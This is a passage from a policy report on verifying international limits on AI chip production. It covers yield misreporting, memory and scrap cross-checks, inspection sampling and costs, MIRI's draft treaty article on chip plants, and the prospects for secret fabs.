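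The hidden dies would also be hard to detect at the gate. If each die measures 800 square millimetres and is as thick as an ordinary wafer, 31,500 of them take up about 20 litres and weigh about 45 kilograms, not counting packaging. A few people could carry them out, so inspectors would have to check staff, parcels and waste. Portal monitoring would be much better at detecting new machines entering the plant, because an EUV machine is about the size of a bus.

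### Memory, packaging and scrap

Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty by comparing the fab's report with records from other companies. Suppose the chip is like Nvidia's B300, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The table shows what the fab's false yield figure would imply at later stages, assuming that one packaging wafer carries 15 accelerators and that no units are lost during packaging.

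| Monthly quantity | If the fab's report were true | If someone packages every working die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working logic dies | 409,500 | 441,000 | 31,500 |
| Accelerators | 204,750 | 220,500 | 15,750 |
| HBM stacks | 1,638,000 | 1,764,000 | 126,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 13,650 | 14,700 | 1,050 |

To turn the hidden dies into accelerators, the cheat would need 126,000 extra HBM stacks and the capacity to package them. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported their deliveries honestly, their reports would show more memory than the declared accelerators required.

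Some chips are also lost in packaging, and a cheat could exaggerate those losses. But if inspectors knew the loss rate to within two percentage points, a cheat could hide only about 4,400 accelerators a month this way, instead of 15,750. Inspectors would also have to allow for the roughly eight weeks that packaging and final testing take. Dies tested in March may not leave as accelerators until May.

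Memory records are most useful when the companies involved have no reason to protect one another. TSMC makes the logic dies and does much of the packaging, so it could falsify both sets of records in the same way, but it buys the memory from other companies, whose records are a separate check. Samsung makes HBM, runs a foundry and packages chips, so a cross-check within Samsung would be weaker. Inspectors would also need to know how much memory was already stockpiled, as they needed to know the opening stock of Iran's centrifuge rotors. The seven million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers in December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The comparison does not work for the many Huawei accelerators that contain no HBM.

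Counting scrapped dies is a more direct way to check yield. Each of the 630,000 dies should end up in a shipment, in stock or in the scrap. At the reported yield of 65%, the fab should have 220,500 failed dies. It actually has 189,000, because 31,500 of the dies it reported as failures work. If it has removed those working dies, the scrap count will be 31,500 short.

The fab could leave the working dies in the scrap during the count and remove them later. Inspectors could prevent this by retesting a few of the scrapped dies and then watching the scrap being destroyed. One in seven of the supposed failures would work, so retesting 15 dies chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one working die. Inspectors would also have to account for wafers that broke before testing, since the fab could hide working dies by overstating how many wafers broke.

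The test that decides which dies are scrapped can still be rigged, because whoever controls the testing machine's program can set the limits so that good dies fail. To check the test, independent inspectors would need a copy of the program or help from the chip's designer. Designers might resist, because the program reveals something about how the chip works. If inspectors can't watch old chips being destroyed, Baker suggests storing the chips until they are obsolete. Scrapped dies could be stored the same way, although the plant would have to guard a growing stock of them.

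### How many chips to examine

Once the chips are in the directory, inspectors don't need to examine them all. Baker gives a formula for the sample they need, a simplified version of one by Shavit:

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

- *n* is the number of chips to examine in a year.
- *F* is the number of rounds of inspection in a year.
- *p* is the chance of catching a violation in each round.
- *M* is the number of chips in violation.
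- *N* is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw.

The formula follows from the chance of missing every bad chip. A single random draw misses with probability 1 − M/N, so the probability that every draw in a round misses is 1 − M/N raised to the power of the number of draws. Setting this equal to 1 − p and taking logarithms gives the number of draws in one round, and multiplying by *F* gives the yearly total. The formula assumes that inspectors could draw the same chip twice, which makes the sample very slightly larger than necessary.

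By late 2025, the top five designers had together shipped about 20 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the directory lists 20.2 million chips, and 10,000 of them are missing from their declared locations or show signs of tampering. Inspectors would have to examine about 4,650 chips, or 0.023% of the total, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of these in a single yearly round.

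| Chips in violation | Chance of detection per round | Rounds per year | Chips to examine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 4,650 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 | 9,300 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 12 | 55,800 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 | 46,500 |

Doubling the sample raises the chance of detection from 90% to 99%. Detecting a violation a tenth as large takes ten times as many inspections.

The sample would also have to grow over time. As chips improve, fewer are needed to provide a given amount of hidden computing power, and those chips are harder to find in a larger total. The sample therefore grows in line with the world's total computing power. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, 4,650 inspections would become about 73,000 after three years.

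Inspectors should sample from all the world's chips rather than audit one company at a time. Shavit points out that a government could make several companies each give a few chips to a forbidden project. If 100 companies each diverted 100 chips, inspectors auditing a single company would have only 100 of the 10,000 diverted chips to find.

The formula works only if every chip could be selected for the sample. The 31,500 dies that the fab hid by misreporting its yield never entered the directory. Inspectors could examine all 20.2 million listed chips, find every one in its place, and learn nothing about accelerators made from the hidden dies. Counting at the factory makes the directory complete enough to sample. Baker adds a separate search of declared data centres, in which inspectors would count the chips in server rooms and check for any not in the directory.

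### What inspections would cost

Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than about ten times as much as the IAEA inspections states already accept, and possibly less.

The number of visits looks manageable. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, according to Baker. When Baker wrote, the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, and fewer of those had advanced AI chips. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs.

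To estimate how many chips inspectors would examine, Baker assumed a future stock of 2.5 billion, more than 100 times the total shipped by late 2025. If a serious violation required 10,000 to 100,000 chips, inspectors would examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year. By Baker's figures, the IAEA already checks about 165,000 items a year, including its seals.

Shavit instead estimated the staff needed to find one large training run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its completion. This would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each could examine 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's inspection total is about 50 times the 4,650 in the example because the inspections are monthly and the violation is smaller, at roughly 1,300 chips running for a month. Shavit assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Nvidia's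 output in 2026 alone should equal more than three quarters of that computing power, so 232 inspectors are probably already too few to find a 1,300-chip training run.

Baker also estimated the losses from interruptions. If examining one AI chip put 100 chips out of use for a day, data centres would lose about 0.006% of their computing time. The corresponding loss from nuclear inspections is about 0.002% of world output. Baker got the AI figure by treating AI chips as if they produced all of the world's output, which greatly overstates the loss.

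These figures leave out the cost of interrupting the fabs, because Baker assumes that inspectors can check production without stopping it, for instance by monitoring what enters and leaves the machines. If that is wrong, Baker says, the costs could be much higher. A two-day stoppage each year, the loss Baker assumes for a nuclear plant, would reduce the fab's annual output by 0.55%. On the assumptions used for the production account, each day of stoppage would mean about 7,350 fewer accelerators, or about $220 million in lost sales at $30,000 each.

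Inspectors could plausibly count wafers without stopping production. PDF Solutions, which sells software to chip makers, says its system has given outside suppliers remote connections to fab equipment for more than 20 years, covering thousands of machines. Suppliers can therefore collect data from machines while they are producing. But fabs invite these suppliers in and have little reason to deceive them. An inspector would need an instrument that the fab could not secretly alter, and installing it might require a stoppage even if using it did not. Fabs could reduce the lost production by fitting the instruments during maintenance.

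Cameras would replace some visits, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners of exported chips could stage a remote video inspection or fake the feed with AI. A fab that controlled the cameras could do the same, so inspectors would have to install their own and visit occasionally to check them.

### Access and trade secrets

The basic inspection methods require no scientific breakthroughs. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as high, and estimate that preparation would take less than a year. This would involve human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and components as medium, and estimate that it would take one to three years to prepare. They are optimistic partly because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips.

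Their estimates assume worldwide political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first American inspectors at Votkinsk arrived under a signed treaty but still waited almost 21 months for routine X-rays. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the report says inspections of data centres could begin almost immediately with current technology, but would require a tighter and more detailed agreement because inspectors need physical access.

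Wasil and colleagues warn that states may find on-site inspections intrusive, and that a plant could conceal some of its manufacturing capacity. They suggest letting inspectors see only what they need for the task. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons inspects plants more intensively when their chemicals pose a greater risk. An AI inspectorate could likewise monitor advanced packaging lines continuously and only occasionally visit fabs that make older chips.

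Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can become less secure by proving that it is keeping an agreement, because an inspector at a sensitive site may notice more than the inspection requires. They are optimistic about data centres, where an inspector relying on sight and hearing would mostly notice the layout and the hardware being inspected.

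Fabs are a harder case. Cimetrix's *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* identifies two kinds of information that need protection: the layout files customers send to foundries, and the foundries' own manufacturing processes. An inspector can do much of the counting without seeing either, but production accounting also requires data on yields and on shipments to each customer, which are also trade secrets.

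The industry is already wary of sharing data with outsiders. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*, Eli Roth of the test equipment maker Teradyne calls it "extremely risk-averse". He favours systems that check every user, device and data stream instead of trusting anyone already connected to the network. This would help protect an inspectorate's connection from hackers, but it would not stop an authorised inspector from passing on what they had learned.

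*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third parties to do the checking, and ways to share data that protect secrets. A third party could compare the records of TSMC and the memory makers and tell governments only whether they matched, much as a small technical staff could do for a coalition of allies. But the third party would hold nearly all the industry's production secrets, so a single leak could do a lot of damage.

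Cryptography could reduce how much data the inspectorate needs to hold. Each day, a plant could calculate a hash of its production records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and send the inspectorate only the hash. Months later, inspectors could request the full records for a few randomly chosen days and check them against the hashes. If the plant had rewritten those records to match its customers' accounts, the hashes would no longer match. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes using hashes and digital signatures to link design files and manufacturing data to the finished chip, and recommends third-party review.

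A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the plant submitted it, but the record could have been false from the start. If a testing machine marked a good die as a failure, the hash would still match. Inspectors would still need to count wafers and retest some of the scrap themselves.

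## A draft treaty on chip production and the problem of secret plants

Counting wafers and scrap works only if governments let inspectors in and the inspectors know about every plant. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty meant to ensure both. MIRI argues that using present methods to build an AI far more capable than people would most likely end in catastrophe, so the treaty would ban large training runs. Article VI covers the factories that make AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist yet.

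### What Article VI would require

The United States and China would start the agreement, and other countries could join. An Executive Council, at first just these two, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions.

Article VI covers plants that make or could make AI chips. Monitoring would start at the fabs that make logic dies and HBM. It would continue through testing, packaging, server assembly and sale, until someone installed the chips in a declared data centre. The technical body would also monitor key inputs, so that nobody could set up a second supply chain unnoticed. If a plant closed or switched to other products, the body would oversee the change and then stop monitoring the plant.

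The article also limits who can buy chips and the machines that make them:

| Item | Sale within or between member countries | Sale to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and their equipment | No restriction | Needs authorisation, with tracking |

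The rules are stricter for equipment because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making new chips. Without these rules, a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year to stop countries from stockpiling them before leaving.

These rules would give China a veto over sales of EUV machines to TSMC for making AI chips. If Taiwan had no formal place in the agreement, such sales would be presumed forbidden under the draft. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it, and the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would be harder to negotiate, because it would cover TSMC, which makes most of the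 world's advanced chips.

The line between equipment for AI chips and equipment for other chips is also unclear, because the same EUV machine can print both AI accelerators and phone chips. Members can freely trade equipment for phone chips, so a buyer could declare a machine for that purpose and later use it to make accelerators.

### Who decides what counts as an AI chip

The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and the term may also include other adaptable hardware. It leaves a more precise definition to an unwritten annex. Other annexes would specify the plants, production steps and monitoring methods. The article therefore requires monitoring but does not specify whether this means cameras, wafer counts or resident inspectors.

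For data centres, the draft mostly avoids the problem by measuring the combined power of the chips. Members would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Article II*, an online version of the definitions, measures only computing speed, while another version also counts memory. Neither version helps at a fab, where people have to know whether a wafer needs monitoring long before anyone builds a cluster.

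Under the draft treaty, inspectors would be expected to recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their matrix-multiplication circuits. But half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators have no HBM, and inspectors would need to study the design or the finished chip to identify the circuits. It would be more practical to define AI chips using the presumption in the American foundry rule and have inspectors check transistor counts.

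Governments would presumably negotiate the first annexes along with the treaty. Later, the technical body would propose changes, which either council member could block. The body's director-general could make some urgent changes alone for up to 30 days, for example to the limits on training runs and the size of clusters that members must declare. The director-general could not change the definition of an AI chip this way. If Huawei introduced an accelerator that fell outside the definition, SMIC could make it without monitoring until China agreed to change the definition.

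### Halting production as a fallback

Under Article VI, a plant that the technical body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the body approves its monitoring. This would give chip companies a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors.

The draft treaty halts production wherever monitoring is "not feasible or implemented", and Article VI has no grace period. Taken literally, any plant without monitoring in place would have to stop making AI chips on the day the treaty took effect. Each month of halted production would mean about 490,000 fewer Nvidia accelerators at the 2026 rate, worth almost $15 billion at $30,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fab inspections would take less than a year to prepare, so governments would need to start preparing well before the treaty took effect.

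Either country could also use its veto to keep the other's suppliers closed. China could block approval for TSMC, and the United States could block approval for SMIC. The United States would have more to lose, since Nvidia's 2026 output has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's.

Inspectors would have to check that production had stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. That could work if the whole plant closed. But TSMC would keep its fabs running to make chips for phones and computers, and from outside they would look much the same as before. A halt to the advanced packaging lines would be easier to verify, because an inspector could easily see that a line was idle.

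Governments could also choose to end production. *Article VII*, which covers how people use chips, mentions the option of closing the industry and destroying existing chips. Anyone who then wanted to build a dangerous AI would first have to rebuild chip production, which would be slow and hard to hide. The draft treaty uses monitoring instead so that people can keep benefiting from AI chips.

### How the draft compares with other proposals

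Koopmanschap and Barten compared MIRI's draft with seven other proposals. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. These are some of the measures they list for keeping track of new chips:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight | In MIRI's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 | Yes |
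| Tracking of chip production | 6 | Yes |
| Inspections of fabs | 3 | Not listed |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 | Yes |
| Export controls on fab equipment | 2 | Yes |
| Caps on chip production | 2 | Yes |

Six proposals call for tracking production and three call for inspecting fabs, a difference that may partly reflect how detailed each proposal is. MIRI's draft, for example, could still require fab inspections in an annex. But tracking production reliably would be hard without access to the plants, and most of the proposals do not specify that access.

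Koopmanschap and Barten also ask what happens as developers learn to train AI with less computing power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 370 in three years. Limits on chips would not stop research into more efficient training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that about half of the innovations used in two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide.

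This trend makes hidden chips much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

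They argue that production control holds up better because inspectors follow each chip from the fab. Whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100, inspectors use the same method and monitor the same number of plants.

Inspectors would have to count chips more accurately as the number needed for a violation fell. If 0.1% of Nvidia's 2026 output escaped monitoring, the missing chips would have the computing power of about 23,000 H100s. That might be tolerable if a dangerous training run needed 100,000 H100s, but not if it needed 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that stealing enough chips in transit would become easier as the number needed fell, but they see no particular number at which production control stops working. Production control would still weaken, though they are probably right that it would remain effective for longer than searching for hidden chips.

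### Could a state build a secret fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant would be too large and complex. If training needed much less computing power, a smaller plant with older technology might be enough. They argue that even this plant would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

Scher and Thiergart also expect that building a covert supply chain would be very difficult, and suggest that international rules and whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. An older brief, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, concludes that bringing the whole supply chain for advanced chips into one country would be extremely difficult and costly, even for the United States.

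EUV machines are the biggest obstacle to a secret plant. ASML knows who has bought its machines, so a secret plant would probably need them from another source. China is developing its own. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) describes a prototype light source from a Shanghai start-up, which says 90% of it is Chinese. The prototype is three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) is similarly cautious about China's claims of a breakthrough.

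A 15-watt light source is far too weak for a commercial fab, but a secret plant would not have to make a profit. Suppose a machine with a 500-watt source exposes 150 wafers an hour, and its speed falls in proportion to the power. At 15 watts it would expose 4.5 an hour. If each finished wafer needed 20 exposures and the machine ran 80% of the time, it would finish about 130 wafers a month. With 63 dies on each wafer and a yield of 70%, that would be enough for nearly 3,000 two-die accelerators a month. But China would first have to build the rest of the machine and make the light source stable enough to run for long periods.

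**Older lithography machines** are a more immediate possibility. SMIC already makes Huawei's dies without EUV, using repeated passes on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130, though Chinese companies are much stronger in equipment for etching and for depositing new layers.

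Five machines a year would do little for China's chip industry as a whole, but they could equip a secret plant. If each machine exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 80% of the time, and each finished wafer needed 60 exposures, five could finish 4,800 wafers a month. Even at a yield of 30%, that would be enough dies for about 45,000 accelerators. New Chinese machines may be much slower and less reliable, and the plant would also need memory and packaging.

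Chips from still older processes might be enough for some dangerous training. China trails in chips below 16 nanometres but dominates the market for older generations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory*. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which TSMC made on a 12-nanometre process without EUV. The training took about a third of the computation that MIRI's draft would allow in a single run. The draft covers older processes back to the 28-nanometre generation by classing all chips from that generation or newer as advanced.

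It takes about eight V100s to match the speed of one H100, and together they use more than three times as much electricity. A data centre that used V100s to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s would therefore draw more than 30 megawatts, well above the level at which satellite searches work. Using older chips would make the fab easier to build but the data centre harder to hide, which supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that the fab is not the only place to look.

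Construction, power and materials could reveal a new plant. Satellite images can show a large building going up, and a fab needs a lot of electricity, but neither sign shows which chips the plant makes. China openly builds fabs for ordinary chips, and a secret production line would be easiest to hide inside one of them because the fab would have a legitimate reason to buy wafers, chemicals and power. Inspectors could look inside only if the annexes to Article VI covered fabs for older chips.

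The dispute over which fabs Huawei controls shows how hard it can be to establish facts even about known plants. SemiAnalysis describes a fast-growing, state-backed network that gets around American export controls.

Staff could also reveal a secret plant. The draft treaty puts the workforce of ten major chip and equipment companies at about 900,000, although only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. It argues that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because companies depend on one another so heavily that a small group would struggle to set up a fab alone. It would also have members protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

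Scher suggests monitoring who uses chip design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A government could get around this by using copies of the software it already had, or by making more chips from an old design.

If evidence pointed to a secret fab, a member could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, which is too little time to empty a fab of its large machines. The Iran nuclear agreement allowed up to 24 days. But the council would have to approve inspections by consensus, rather than by majority as in the Iran agreement, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies partly on national intelligence services to compensate for this weakness, and permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes against a project to build superintelligence.

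### Objections to the draft

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in a War on the Rocks article, argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections might reveal too much. MIRI's draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, and lets countries have stricter rules for inspectors at sensitive data centres.

But the draft treaty also requires the monitoring body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it collects, unfiltered. If that included yields and customer lists, Beijing would receive TSMC's and Washington would receive SMIC's. The draft includes this rule on the assumption that each government will insist on its own analysis. A neutral third party would protect the secrets better, but both governments would have to trust it.

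The United States and China would control the council at first, although Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have many of the plants and machines. The authors leave open whether other countries would join it. They accept that governments could misuse some of the monitoring for authoritarian purposes, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be riskier because the winner might gain unrivalled power. This argument supports some central control, but it does not explain why two countries should hold all the vetoes.

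Critics also worry about surveillance of ordinary people. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments would not need to monitor personal devices. It cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and argues that nobody could secretly link so many. That is reassuring now, but if the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, less than 0.4% of the same devices would be enough after three years.

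**Loss of useful chips.** MIRI replies that the draft lets companies keep making monitored chips and people keep using existing AI models. But another article would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Scher suggests that inspectors at fabs could check whether new chips had improved in forbidden ways. Nvidia could replace worn-out chips but might not be able to release its next generation. That would be a large setback for medicine, science and other uses that MIRI wants to protect.

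MIRI accepts that governments lack the political will to sign the draft now, but argues that a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the dangers could change this quickly. It proposes starting with smaller steps. China and the United States would first track AI chips at home and share limited information. Later they would notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits.

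Barnett's analysis supports an early start. He considers a government's refusal of international verification reversible, because the government can change its mind, but losing the ability to track new production would be hard to reverse. The main danger is that chipmaking could spread to many more plants, perhaps through a new manufacturing method, though he thinks such a method is unlikely in the near term.

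Article VI covers new production, but millions of AI chips are already in use. A separate article would give members 120 days to find and register clusters above the limit and move them to declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Barnett thinks existing chips would be much harder to track than new ones.

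TSMC's production records could help reconstruct the total. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya proposes that the company publish a hash of those records now, before a treaty gives anyone a strong reason to change them. Even unaltered records would show only what TSMC believed when it made the chips, so the dies that reached Huawei would be listed as Sophgo's.
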